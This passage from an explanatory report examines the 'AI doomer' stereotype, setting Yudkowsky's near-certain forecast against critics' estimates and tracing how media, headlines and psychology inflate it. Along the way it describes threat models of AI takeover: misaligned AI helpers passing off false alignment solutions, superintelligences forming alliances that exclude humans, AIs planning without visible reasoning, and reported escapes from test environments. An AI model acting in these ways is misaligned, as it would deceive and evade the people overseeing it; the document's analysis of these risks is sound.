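*Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, a reply to a blogger who had called the book's authors overconfident, says the book argues that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with modern methods, not that readers should be more than 90% sure of this. That is a fair point about the book's logic, since people often say flatly that something will happen without meaning that it is 100% certain. But readers will naturally take an unhedged title as a sign of great confidence, and in this case they are right, since Yudkowsky's estimate is above 95%.

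Yudkowsky has sometimes sounded unconditionally certain of doom. In the April 2022 post, he wrote that humanity wasn't going to solve alignment, or even try very hard, and called survival "unattainable". He said that doubling humanity's chances would only take them "from 0% to 0%", and suggested that people aim to help humanity die with dignity instead. He published the post on April Fool's Day, but according to a clarification that he and Soares endorsed, the pessimism was serious and the joke was in the title and the last answer.

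Even that post isn't fatalistic. Yudkowsky measured dignity by humanity's log odds of survival, so every doubling of the odds earns the same credit. Raising the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% counts for about as much as raising it from 33% to 50%. The measure makes sense only if the chance is above zero, because doubling zero achieves nothing. When an imagined questioner asked whether dignity meant accepting certain death and giving up a hopeless fight, he replied, "Don't be ridiculous." He also said he had fought hardest when survival seemed about 50% likely.

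In an addendum to his TIME article, Yudkowsky said he didn't think governments would adopt his proposals, and wrote, "I expect that we all die." In the next paragraph, he said that if a coalition of nuclear powers decided to act, "maybe we wouldn't die". He was pessimistic about both the technology and the politics, but thought a different decision could change the outcome. "Nearly certain of doom" fairly describes what he wrote in 2022 and 2023, but "certain" exaggerates it, though some of his wording makes the exaggeration understandable.

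### Replies about goals

Christiano responded to *AGI Ruin* later the same month in the post *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He agreed that powerful AI systems had a good chance of deliberately and permanently disempowering humanity. But he thought natural selection was a weak analogy for training and animal breeding a better one, because developers can deliberately shape what an AI learns. He thought that if someone had bred humans for friendliness and obedience, people might well be friendly and obedient in the situations they now face.

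The blogger who called the authors overconfident puts the chance that misaligned AI will take over or cause extinction at 2.6%, and makes a similar argument. Natural selection never tested how people would behave in a world with birth control, whereas developers can train an AI in many different settings and punish any sign of hostility. The blogger also pointed out that the AI models of the time were mostly friendly and that their written reasoning showed no sign of planning a takeover.

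The friendliness of current models is some evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares's view, but they would expect it even if they were right, because they think an AI will usually behave well while it is too weak to take over. The absence of plotting in models' written reasoning is better evidence, as long as a model can't plan without writing its plans down. It is weaker evidence about newer models that can solve harder problems without visible reasoning.

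Readers of the book disagree about how well it argues this step. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls the step the crux and "barely justified". It asks why AI systems should develop bizarre preferences when almost all living things have fairly normal ones. Alexander, who is also much less pessimistic than the authors, thinks they do "a remarkably good job" with it. But an analogy with one case of evolution producing general intelligence can show that training might go wrong in this way without showing that it will 95% of the time.

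People also disagree about what an AI with the wrong goals would do. The blogger argues that only an AI with an unlimited goal would have to take over the world, and that most people's aims don't require them to conquer anything. In *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)*, Alexander suggests that an AI that secretly wanted to make sugar crystals might do better by trading with people than by joining a rebellion with another AI that wanted protein crystals. It might even reveal what had gone wrong with its goals in return for $1 million to spend on crystals.

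Yudkowsky thinks superintelligences could prove to each other that they would keep their promises, and that humans, who can't do this, would be left out of their alliances. Alexander agreed that this would be "a very bad omen" if true, but expected AI to become good at alignment research before it could make such deals.

### Replies about power and learning from failure

Few of these critics dispute that a superintelligence could defeat humanity. The blogger thinks there is an 80% chance that it could kill or disempower everyone if nothing stopped it earlier. Alexander noted that some scientists consider the most powerful kinds of nanotechnology impossible. Without them, an AI that killed everyone too early would lose its power supply, so it might have to wait until robots ran most of industry. That would give people more time but wouldn't necessarily save them.

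The reply to the fourth step is more important. Christiano agreed that alignment has to work on the first critical try, but accused Yudkowsky of confusing this with a different claim, that people can't learn much about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. Christiano thought they could learn a great deal. He also expected that by the time any AI could overpower humanity with nanotechnology, other AI systems would have transformed research or caused a catastrophe in a more ordinary way.

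In 2023 Alexander framed this as a question of whether an AI able to invent superweapons in secret would come before or after AIs that could work out how to stop it, given all the computing power and human help they needed. He thought it would come after, and this was the main reason his estimate was about 33% and not higher. He imagined millions of AIs, each as capable as Einstein, working on alignment for the equivalent of centuries of human effort.

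His argument fails if those helpers are secretly misaligned, because they could hand over a convincing but false solution to alignment. Alexander compared relying on such helpers to defending the United States against the Soviet Union with a military unit made up entirely of Soviet spies. The argument therefore depends largely on whether people can check a solution they couldn't have invented. Many students can confirm that calculus works, although it took Newton to invent it. But a pessimistic friend of Alexander's pointed out that Newton's theory of gravity also looked correct, and it took Einstein to notice that it was slightly wrong.

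The speed of progress also matters, because if AI improves gradually, each generation can help people prepare for the next, while a sudden jump would leave no time to prepare. Alexander criticized the book for giving Sable a new "parallel scaling technique" that makes it much more intelligent almost at once. He thought this assumption replaced the scenario moderates expect, in which many competing AIs improve over years, with the one MIRI expects. He wrote in *Book Review* that if Yudkowsky and Soares consider such a jump likely, it is their main disagreement with everyone else and they should have spent more time defending it.

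Events since 2023 have helped both sides. AI systems have produced hundreds of mathematical results without trying to take over the world, which fits Alexander's prediction that brilliant but manageable AIs would come first. But he imagined AI reaching the level of a human genius in the 2030s and becoming able to kill everyone in the 2040s. If AI research speeds up as sharply as Christiano now thinks it could, people would have much less time to learn from mistakes, even without a sudden jump.

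Christiano's September 2026 warning about losing control of superintelligence is also closer to the book's title than his 2022 reply was. He still thinks only that most people "could" die, while the book says everyone will, and he thinks it more likely than Yudkowsky does that someone will improve alignment or slow development in time.

### From 2.6% to near-certainty

The blogger's estimate is the product of five probabilities, each conditional on nothing earlier having prevented the catastrophe. The last column shows how the total would change if only that row's probability rose to 95%.

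| What has to happen | Blogger's probability | New total if this rises to 95% |
|---|---|---|
| People build superintelligent agents | 90% | 2.7% |
| Ordinary training fails to align them | 30% | 8.2% |
| Better alignment methods fail too | 30% | 8.2% |
| People don't shut AI down after a near miss | 40% | 6.2% |
| The AI is able to kill or disempower everyone | 80% | 3.1% |

Raising the three middle probabilities together takes the total to about 62%, while raising only the first and last takes it to 3.2%. The disagreement between this critic and Yudkowsky is therefore almost entirely about whether people can align AI and whether they will respond to warnings. They largely agree that people will build superintelligence and that it could win.

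Even with all five probabilities at 95%, their product is only 77%. Near-certainty requires about 98% on each. Soares has objected that this method tends to produce estimates that are too low. One reason is that the steps are connected. If ordinary training fails to align a superintelligence, that is evidence that alignment is hard, so better methods are more likely to fail too. The blogger's probabilities are meant to allow for this, but people may not adjust them enough. The 2.6% also excludes other ways AI could cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, which the blogger puts at perhaps 8%.

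MacAskill's estimate allows for much more danger. He has called the existential risk from an AI takeover "high, but not extremely high", and gave 1% to 40% as an example. He favors many measures that each reduce the risk a little. MIRI thinks such measures are far too weak. In Alexander's summary of its attitude, MIRI likens them to wearing a hard hat against an asteroid.

### What to do about uncertainty

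The forecaster Nuño Sempere wrote in early 2023 that estimates such as an 80% chance of doom by 2070 seemed wrong to him, and gave about 10% himself. He distrusted long chains of reasoning built on imprecise concepts. Some early arguments had imagined AI designs very different from today's, and he wasn't sure which conclusions still applied. Sempere accepted that multiplying the probabilities of each step might bias an estimate downward, but he thought the estimate might also be low because doom requires several things to go wrong. He wanted to give some weight to both explanations.

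Sempere also worried about which arguments people get to hear. A small, intelligent community had spent years developing the case for AI risk, while people who found it implausible mostly moved on to other things. Even a fair-minded newcomer would find that the worried side had an answer to every objection, as a newcomer to Christian apologetics might. Winning a debate is therefore weaker evidence that the arguments for AI risk are right, though this doesn't show that they are wrong.

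Sempere estimated about a 40% chance that advanced, power-seeking AI would be possible and affordable by 2070, which now looks much too low. His point about selection doesn't depend on that estimate, although far more people now work on both sides of the question than in 2023.

Sempere thought that the higher someone's estimate, the more the possibility of unknown factors should pull it back toward 50%. Yudkowsky thinks such factors usually make matters worse. He wrote that if engineers misunderstand rocketry, their first rocket normally explodes sooner than they feared, rather than reaching its target on half the expected fuel.

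Each approach is sensible in some cases. A rocket needs thousands of parts to work, so a random mistake is far more likely to destroy it than to improve it. But many predicted disasters never happened because the people predicting them had overlooked something. In *Success without dignity*, Karnofsky argues that without a conclusive argument for doom, we should assume by default that luck could be enough. He admits that his picture of how humanity might survive is vague and may be wishful. Yudkowsky would reply that people also have a vague picture of success before a first rocket launch.

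## How a few speakers came to represent the whole group

Of the 35 people on the volunteer-edited list who don't dismiss the risk, four are near-certain of doom, but the stereotype extends their view to the other 31. One possible reason is that extreme views spread more easily. Before an opinion shapes the public's picture of a group, someone has to voice it, an editor has to pick it, a writer has to shorten it, and readers have to remember it. No published study seems to have followed opinions about AI risk through all these steps. Some evidence exists on each step, but not all of it supports this explanation.

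### Who speaks in public

Employees of AI companies have good reasons to sound moderate. Coxon wrote in his resignation post, quoted by Axios, that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. Yudkowsky has no product to sell, and MIRI's main objective is to persuade governments to act, so arguing in public is a large part of his job. Someone who puts the chance of doom at 10% and spends the week running experiments has less reason to go on a podcast.

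However, the warning that reached the most people did not come from anyone known to be near-certain. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares the audiences for three resignations:

| Who resigned | Date | What they wrote | Views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, OpenAI | May 2024 | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic | February 2026 | "the world is in peril" | About 1 million in 48 hours |
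| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | September 2026 | AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade" | Over 100 million within days |

Sharma used more alarming language than Leike but drew about a sixth as many readers, so alarming language probably wasn't what mattered most. Lichtenberg thinks the main difference was timing. A majority of the public came to oppose data centers in February and March 2026, and by September at least 71% of Americans opposed having one built nearby, so Coxon's audience was already angry at the industry. Coxon also credited timing, but pointed to recent incidents in which AI systems had escaped from test environments.

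Lichtenberg's other explanation is an "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a process in which a claim comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it, whether or not it is true. The stereotype could spread this way, becoming more familiar each time a commentator repeats that AI researchers think we are doomed, without anyone having to check how many researchers said so.

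### Whom editors choose

A resignation gives editors an event to report, which they don't have when a researcher still thinks the risk is 5%. Coxon gave the Wall Street Journal an exclusive before posting, and Fortune (2026) reports that he began a media tour the same day. A hostile opinion piece in the Daily Wire listed Variety, TIME, NBC News and Fox among the outlets that covered him, and complained that the national coverage didn't mention how briefly he had worked at Anthropic. Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman told CNN's readers in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that his revelations were "not new".

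Yudkowsky's prominence in the press is also partly due to timing. His TIME article came out just after the open letter of March 2023, when editors wanted reactions to it. The 2025 book gave them another reason to feature him, and its title needed no explanation.

But the available counts suggest that people who are nearly certain of doom appear less often in AI coverage than they would if editors strongly favored them. In *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, Barakat (2024) analyzed a sample of New York Times articles from January to March 2024. In that sample, 67% of the people quoted worked in the commercial technology industry, and only 3.5% of the people mentioned came from civil society organizations. Three of the four near-certain people on the list (Tegmark, Yampolskiy and Yudkowsky) work at universities or nonprofits, so they belong to the groups that the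 newspaper quoted less.

Older British figures are similar. Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* describes a 2018 study in which nearly 60% of articles about AI were tied to industry products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Nielsen (2024), then the institute's director, acknowledged plenty of sensationalist coverage of killer robots and existential risks, but thought the larger problem was that journalists repeated companies' claims uncritically.

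Even when journalists write about the dangers of AI, extinction is not their usual subject. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) sorted news coverage from 27 countries into six kinds of risk. Existential risk came fifth, behind societal, legal, content-safety and cognitive risks and ahead of only environmental ones. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) covered six countries, with 7,983 articles from the United States and 2,114 from Britain, and found the most emphasis on a combined category of socioeconomic and environmental risks. The two studies ranked environmental harm very differently because they defined their categories differently, so the exact rankings don't mean much.

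Articles that mention existential risk can be a small share of AI coverage and still be numerous. A researcher writing for a University of Nottingham blog searched a news database on 8 June 2023 for British press articles that mentioned both AI and "existential risk", and found more than 2,000. The same day, newspapers reported a warning from an adviser to the prime minister that AI could be powerful enough to kill many humans within two years.

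None of these counts measures how worried the quoted people were. Barakat classified people by where they worked, and the international studies classified articles by type of risk. According to *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), there is still relatively little large-scale research on how people discuss AI. A useful study would record the p(doom) of everyone quoted in articles about extinction and compare the results with a survey. Until someone does that, the claim that editors disproportionately choose people who are nearly certain of doom is plausible but unproven.

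### Pairing zero with 99%

Alexander complained in 2023 that debates usually set someone who thinks the risk is zero against someone who doesn't. Field also introduces the expert survey with a contrast, between Yampolskiy, who puts the risk at 99%, and LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero. This makes sense in a study of why experts disagree, because the reasons are easiest to see when the views are far apart. Tegmark's debate with Ball was useful for the same reason. But a person who sees many such pairings and no surveys could easily conclude that almost everyone holds one extreme view or the other.

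*Does Media Coverage of Partisan Polarization Affect Political Attitudes* (2017) describes experiments on American politics in which people who saw news coverage of a polarized electorate came to believe that voters were more polarized. Their own positions on the issues became more moderate, apparently because the extreme examples put them off, but they also came to dislike the opposing party more. If AI debates have similar effects, pairing LeCun with Yampolskiy would make viewers more moderate but lead them to think other people are more polarized.

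### What the headlines keep

Headlines about AI risk often suggest more extreme views than the articles do. Gizmodo headlined one article *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*, but wrote in it that the crux of his message was "a little more subtle", namely that a race between companies could lead to AI that nobody can control. Gizmodo also quoted Coxon calling the word "doomer" "kind of insane", since the heads of the AI companies have publicly said similar things.

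The New Yorker's March 2024 feature "Among the A.I. Doomsayers" is the source cited in the volunteer-edited list of estimates for Marc Andreessen's p(doom) of 0%. The December 2025 MIT Technology Review feature, whose title describes "doomers" as undeterred, included Hinton, whose usual estimate is 10–20%. Lichtenberg's headline refers to an "AI doomer moment", but the article mentions none of the four people who are nearly certain of doom, and the only probabilities of catastrophe in it are Hinton's and Hubinger's.

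These examples show moderates getting plenty of coverage. Headlines that describe them with a word many readers associate with certainty are a bigger problem than editors leaving them out.

Some quotations are also more fun to repeat than others. To illustrate what AI researchers fear, Wennerberg quotes a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which AI spreads biological weapons through major cities and drones hunt down the survivors. The group also describes better outcomes, including one in which humanity slows down and people celebrate the arrival of superintelligence with champagne. It gives only a few short paragraphs to the option of not building superintelligence, and Wennerberg calls them "far less lurid".

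Later in the essay, Wennerberg imagines believing in "a 10-50% chance of human extinction next year". Neither quoted researcher had said that. Hubinger's figure was for a decade, and Shlegeris's also covered outcomes that people could survive. Wennerberg was trying to take the warnings seriously and had quoted both figures accurately a few paragraphs earlier, but still remembered them as more extreme than they were.

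### A podcast search and a reordered list

Even people who want to show the range of opinion can leave out part of it. In 2026 the developer of a search tool covering 392 podcast episodes announced that p(doom) ranged from 10% to 99%. The developer complained that most discussions flatten the disagreement into "doomers vs optimists" and intended the tool to show something more interesting.

Commenters pointed out that the range excluded everyone who gave a lower number or refused to give one, and the developer agreed. The episodes came from shows such as AXRP and The Inside View, which mostly interview people who already take AI risk seriously. Sceptics like LeCun rarely appear on these shows and tend to reject the question when they do. The developer also withdrew a remark that MacAskill's estimate, given as 10–20%, was among the lowest "in serious circles", calling the phrasing "sloppy".

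The announcement also appears to have misstated Kokotajlo's estimate, which nobody seems to have pointed out. It put him at around 20%, though his published figure is 70–80%. It included three people missing from the volunteer-edited list: Scott Alexander at around 20%, Sundar Pichai of Google at about 10%, and the AI safety educator Robert Miles at 90–99%. If all three were added to that list, five of its 42 people, or 12%, would be nearly certain of doom. Selecting people from podcasts therefore left out the lowest estimates but did not make everyone look nearly certain.

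PauseAI's list of estimates shows how much the order of a list can matter. Copies of the PauseAI page from October and November 2024 begin with LeCun, and the November copy ends with Yampolskiy. By May 2026 the order had reversed:

| | November 2024 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First three entries for people or groups | LeCun, superforecasters, Buterin | Yampolskiy, Yudkowsky, Hendrycks |
| Last entry for a person or group | Yampolskiy | LeCun |
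| Number of people and groups | 23 | 26 |
| Comparisons with other dangers | None | Five |

The 2024 copies are test versions of the site, so they don't prove what ordinary visitors saw. But PauseAI's French group published *Classement p(doom) des scientifiques* in the same lowest-first order, which suggests this was the normal one. It isn't clear when or why PauseAI changed the order.

The people on the list hardly changed, and none of the three additions, Emad Mostaque, Reid Hoffman and Nate Silver, was nearly certain of doom. A visitor who reads every entry gets much the same information from both versions, but one who reads only the top three would think the experts were relaxed in 2024 and close to despair in 2026. The newer version also ranks the estimates alongside physical dangers. Between Yudkowsky and Hendrycks is "Russian Roulette (10 trigger pulls)", which would kill about 84%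 of players if they spun the cylinder of a six-shooter before each pull. These comparisons make the numbers more vivid and probably make the highest ones easier to remember.

### What audiences remember

No study seems to have asked the public what share of people concerned about AI are certain of doom. Psychologists and political scientists have studied similar errors about political parties and social media users, but applying their results to this group is an inference.

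For *The Parties in our Heads* (2017), Ahler and Sood surveyed 1,000 Americans in March 2015, asking what percentage of each party's supporters belonged to four groups that people associate with that party.

| Group | True share | Average guess | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans earning over $250,000 a year | 2.2% | 38.2% | 1,636% |
| Democrats who are gay, lesbian or bisexual | 6.3% | 31.7% | 403% |
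| Democrats who are atheist or agnostic | 8.7% | 28.7% | 230% |
| Democrats in a labor union | 10.5% | 39.3% | 274% |
| Republicans aged 65 or over | 21.3% | 39.1% | 84% |
| Democrats who are Black | 23.9% | 41.9% | 75% |
| Republicans who are evangelical | 34.3% | 41.6% | 21% |
| Republicans who are Southern | 35.7% | 40.4% | 13% |

The average overestimate was 342%, though the figure for high earners accounts for much of that. Without it, the average is 157%.

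Ahler and Sood argue that people picture a group by traits that are much more common inside it than outside, even if few members have them. Few Republicans earn over $250,000, but people associate wealth with Republicans, so they picture a rich one. Near-certainty of doom fits this definition. It may be rare among people concerned about AI risk, but nobody who is unconcerned holds it, so it distinguishes the two groups better than almost anything else could. A 5% estimate of doom distinguishes them poorly, because plenty of AI researchers who give that estimate spend little time worrying about it.

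On the list, 11% of concerned people are near-certain of doom, which is close to the share of Democrats who are union members. If people overestimated both shares equally, they would guess that about 40% of the concerned were near-certain. That would be a large error, but still well short of "everyone", so this mechanism can't produce the stereotype alone.

People made bigger mistakes about the party they opposed. Democrats overestimated the size of the groups in their own party by 214% on average, and Republicans overestimated the same groups by 306%. For seven of the eight groups, the people who followed political news most closely made the largest errors. Ahler and Sood suspect that the media teach people the stereotypes, though they note that a correlation can't establish this.

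Part of the pattern may have a simpler explanation, which is that people who didn't know the answer guessed "about a third" whatever the group. The true shares in the table run from 2% to 36%, but the average guesses all fall between 29% and 42%. Kardosh and Sklar (2026) describe a dispute over this in *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation*. Some researchers think uncertain people shift their answers toward the size they expect groups in general to be, which inflates their estimates of small groups. Kardosh and Sklar argue that members of small groups also stand out, so observers notice and remember them more. Ahler and Sood concluded from their experiments that poor numeracy did not fully explain the errors, and uncertainty alone would not obviously explain why keen followers of the news did worse. All of these explanations predict that people would overestimate a small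 minority who are nearly certain of doom.

Westfall, Van Boven and colleagues (2015), in *Perceiving Political Polarization in the United States*, studied opinions instead of membership. They used more than 20,000 responses to a national election survey from 1970 to 2008, in which people placed themselves and both parties on seven-point scales for ten issues. People typically perceived the gap between Democrats and Republicans as about twice its real size. Those with strong party loyalties or extreme views saw the widest gaps, and independents saw narrower ones. By analogy, committed opponents of AI regulation would be most likely to think that all doomers are certain, and committed campaigners for a pause would be most likely to think that all sceptics put the risk at zero.

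Psychologists also find that people see members of other groups as more alike than members of their own, which *Our Robots, Our Team* calls the outgroup homogeneity effect. The effect may apply mainly to bad behavior. In *Asymmetric cognitive learning mechanisms underlying the persistence of intergroup bias*, participants who saw one member of another group behave badly tended to expect the same of the rest, but they did not generalize this way from good behavior. If readers treat AI researchers similarly, a researcher who says everyone will die could change their view of the whole field, while one who says everyone will probably be fine could change only their view of that researcher.

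### Loud minorities online

Much of the AI debate takes place on X, where a few people write a large share of what everyone reads. *Inside the funhouse mirror factory* (Robertson, del Rosario and Van Bavel, 2024) argues that this imbalance makes extreme opinions look normal on social media. It cites, for example, a figure that 3% of active accounts are toxic but produce 33% of all content. Readers don't correct for the imbalance. *People Overestimate How Many Social Media Users Post Harmful Content* found, across three representative samples totaling 1,090 Americans, that people thought 43% of Reddit users had posted severely toxic comments, although small, very active groups write most of them.

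A vocal minority can make its view look common, whether it posts toxic comments or sincere predictions of doom. *The "Majority Illusion" in Social Networks* explains how who follows whom can add to this effect. Suppose 100 concerned people post about AI and ten of them are near-certain of doom. A reader who follows five of the 100 at random will usually see one near-certain account or none. But if three of the five most famous accounts are near-certain, a reader who follows those five will see that view in 60% of them, though only 10% of the whole group holds it.

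### Researchers misjudge their own field

The closest thing to a direct test is a 2024 survey of about 125 alignment researchers by AE Studio, an organization that does alignment research. The researchers gave their own views on various statements and then guessed their community's views. They generally did not expect AGI within five years, but they wrongly predicted that most of their colleagues did. They also wrongly predicted that colleagues would see safety research and work on making AI more capable as incompatible.

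Both errors were toward the stereotype, and members of the group made them, so hostility can't explain them. A more likely reason is that the colleagues with the shortest timelines talk about them most. In a parallel survey, roughly 250 effective altruists overestimated how promising their community considered work on AI risk, predicting an average of 4.43 out of 5 when the actual average was 3.84. AE Studio similarly suggests that they may have been reflecting the priorities of large funders such as Open Philanthropy.

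The evidence is limited because AE Studio recruited almost all its respondents through posts on two online forums and didn't ask about p(doom). The alignment researchers also predicted their colleagues' opinions of different research methods very accurately, so they didn't misjudge everything.

### Did the near-certain simply get there first?

A less suspicious explanation for Yudkowsky's prominence is that he earned it. He has worked on alignment since 2001, long before most people now in the field, and has made his case at great length. A journalist tracing the origins of the worry about AI would have had to talk to him, however likely he thought doom was.

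This must be partly right, but other people also wrote early and in detail without becoming symbols of the group. A list of estimates kept by AI Impacts includes Toby Ord, whose 2020 book *The Precipice* gives a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within about a century, and Joseph Carlsmith, who wrote a long report on whether power-seeking AI is an existential risk and put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at over 10%. Soares's estimate on the same list, 77%, comes from his comments on Carlsmith's report, so at least in that exchange the pessimist was replying to an argument the moderate had set out. The list gives Yudkowsky's 2022 estimate as "~1", or about 100%.

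Ord and Carlsmith are too few to show that certainty made the difference. Yudkowsky started about two decades before either of their works appeared, writes more provocatively, and made a far more drastic proposal, to bomb rogue data centers. Hinton is a counterexample, since he is far from certain of doom and at least as famous as Yudkowsky, though he began warning the public only in 2023. Being early and thorough can explain why so many people have heard of Yudkowsky, but not why they assume that Hinton agrees with him.

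## Who uses the label, and to whom it has been applied

### Government officials and executives

David Sacks, a technology investor and then the White House's AI adviser, used "doomer" for two different groups within about three months. In an August 2025 post, which *David Sacks on the current state of AI* (2025) reprints, he used it for people who expected a "rapid take-off", in which one company's AI improves itself until it is far ahead of every rival. Sacks argued that the opposite was happening, with the leading models scoring similarly on the same tests, companies overtaking one another, and models specializing in different skills. He called the situation "Goldilocks" because five major American companies were competing vigorously, but conceded that it could change, according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025).

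This evidence counts against the views of some people concerned about AI risk but not others. Christiano expected fairly gradual progress and still put the chance of an AI takeover at 22% in 2023. Alexander, whose estimate was about 33% that year, didn't expect AI to be able to kill everyone until the 2040s. The fact that companies were overtaking one another in 2025 gave neither of them a reason to lower his estimate. Self-improvement had not been ruled out either. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the systems of the next few years would probably drive more and more of their own development, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*.

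In November 2025 Sacks wrote that public distrust of AI wasn't organic, and blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Fortune (2025) describes this as an alleged $1 billion plot by billionaires linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The supposed funders included Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the crypto exchange FTX, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Used this way, the label applies to people because of who funds them, whatever they believe. Karnofsky, for example, ran Open Philanthropy, which Moskovitz largely funded, but he rejects the view that doom is nearly certain.

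Polls suggest that most of the distrust has other causes. In a 2026 Reuters/Ipsos survey cited by Lichtenberg, 77% of respondents were worried about rising electricity rates. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* reports that most Americans are pessimistic about AI's future impact, but generally because of nearer concerns such as automation at work and damage to human relationships. A well-funded campaign could have added to the distrust, but few people's distrust seems to depend on a fear of extinction.

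The word had become broader still by January 2026, when Sacks warned that pessimism could cost the United States the AI race. Fortune (2026) explained the "AI doomer mindset" he was warning about as the view that unconstrained AI will eventually be a net negative for humanity. Someone with a p(doom) of zero could hold that view because they expect AI to destroy more jobs than it creates. Sacks wanted rapid development with little regulation, and Fortune reported that he equated calls for more safety with giving up the race. Such a broad label is useful for making that case because it lets a speaker treat a reply to Yudkowsky as a reply to everyone the label covers, including people who worry only about jobs.

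Jensen Huang also has a financial interest in the argument. His company, Nvidia, sells AI chips, and Semafor reports that Amodei's proposals include controls on exporting such chips to China. The people Huang calls "doomers" include some whose policies would reduce Nvidia's sales, though that doesn't make him wrong about extinction.

### Critics who think talk of doom helps the companies

Some of the harshest critics of AI companies also dislike talk of doom, because they think it makes the companies stronger. In *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) responded to Altman, Amodei and Musk, who had all just urged a slowdown in AI development. She called talk of existential risk "a highly convenient way" to avoid addressing harms that AI already causes. She also found the timing suspicious, because opposition to data centers was growing and schools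 had begun to ban AI from classrooms.

None of the three executives is near-certain of doom. Amodei has said 25%, Musk has gone as high as 20%, and Altman has given only a minimum. But Lennard's argument doesn't depend on their estimates or, she says, on their sincerity. Senators who spend an afternoon on extinction can't spend it on data centers, whatever probability the witness gives.

The science writer Philip Ball made a similar case in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published in Prospect in October 2026. He argued that the industry had set the terms of the debate by cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand. He thought the distinction between the industry's "boosters" and its "doomers" was less clear than it seems, since both treat AI as extraordinarily powerful. He thought people should challenge that framing rather than argue about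 probabilities.

Ball's own examples weaken the idea that the industry imposed the story. He cites Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, published in 2014, the year before OpenAI was founded, and Hinton, who left Google so that he could speak more freely. The companies didn't start the story, though they may well have exploited it.

In *I don't believe AI will kill us all*, Kat Tenbarge (2026) describes a "billionaire campaign to profit from your panic". Sacks had also blamed billionaires, but his account is hard to reconcile with hers if both describe the same campaign. He thought billionaires' money was turning the public against AI, while she thinks the panic is making billionaires richer.

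The AI researcher Gary Marcus makes a more careful version of the argument. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) thinks doomers have enriched the AI companies by accident, because investors hear that AI is powerful enough to kill everyone and "toss in billions more". He says that none of the safety work doomers paid for has produced a working solution to the core problem.

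Marcus defended Coxon against false claims about his career, but also called him an apparent "card-carrying" doomer. He then presumed that Coxon's argument resembled Yudkowsky and Soares's, while acknowledging that Coxon hadn't set one out. A reader could easily conclude that Coxon shares their near-certainty, though in his famous sentence Coxon said only that AI "could" kill us all.

### Amodei, Mowshowitz and Shapira

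"I get very angry when people call me a doomer," Amodei said on the *Big Technology Podcast* in July 2025, as reported by Fortune (2025). He imitated a critic saying, "This guy's a doomer. He wants to slow things down." His main evidence against the charge was his father's death. According to The Decoder, his father died in 2006 of a disease, and a few years later researchers found a cure that raised the recovery rate from 50% to 95%. Amodei said this had shown him how urgent the benefits of AI are.

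He was objecting to a claim about his motives and policies as much as to one about his forecast. By September 2026 he was publicly urging a slowdown, so part of the critic's description has since come true. But a person can want a slowdown without being certain of doom, for example if they put the chance at 25%.

Six months after that interview, Amodei used the word against other people in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, which warned against both "doomerism" and dismissing the risks. He argued that disaster was plausible but not inevitable. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who puts the chance of doom between 50% and 90%, objected in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that Amodei was trying to look like the reasonable person between two extremes. Mowshowitz thought this was unfair to people who state the danger plainly.

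Both men have a point. If "doomerism" means believing disaster is inevitable, Amodei is right that he doesn't believe that. But most people who hear the word as an insult don't believe it either, and some had reason to feel that Amodei was giving others a label he had been angry to receive.

Liron Shapira, by contrast, chose the label "doomer" for himself. In March 2025 he cross-posted an interview to the feed of his show, Doom Debates, under the title *How an AI Doomer Sees The World*. The topics included strategies for reducing the risk, which a fatalist would have little reason to discuss. When he debated the economist Robin Hanson, whose p(doom) is below 1%, Shapira described his position as "similar to Eliezer's: P(doom) on the order of 50%".

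Shapira calls himself a doomer, hosts a show about doom, and compares himself to Yudkowsky, the best-known pessimist in the field. Their reasoning may be similar, but their estimates differ. Shapira's 50% means he thinks humanity is as likely to be fine as not, while Yudkowsky's 95% is odds of 19 to 1 in favor of doom. Measured by odds, Shapira is closer to someone at 10%, which is 9 to 1 against doom, than to Yudkowsky.

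### The attack of April 2026

On 10 April 2026 a 20-year-old man attacked Sam Altman's home in San Francisco and then went to OpenAI's headquarters, where police arrested him. Nobody was hurt. Federal officials allege that he planned to kill Altman and had written of humanity's "impending extinction".

Two days later Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI and a technology investor, wrote on X that "the doomers" should take a serious look at "what they have helped incite". The Philadelphia Inquirer took "the doomers" to mean the community that studies and warns about extreme outcomes from superintelligence. If that reading is right, the label covered people whose estimates of the risk ranged from a few percent to over 99%. Some X users replied that AI executives had often warned of disaster too. Altman, the victim, had signed the 2023 Statement on AI Risk, so a broad enough definition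 of "doomer" would include him.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, made the argument behind Krishnan's accusation better than he did. She told Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, that when people like Yudkowsky keep insisting extinction is imminent, nobody should be surprised if someone takes extreme action. She argued that young, anxious people looking for a purpose can become radicalized even if no speaker calls for violence. She also pointed to a warning sign from November 2025, when OpenAI told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place after callers told police that a co-founder of Stop AI was threatening to kill people there. Stop AI says that it removed him that year and is committed to nonviolence.

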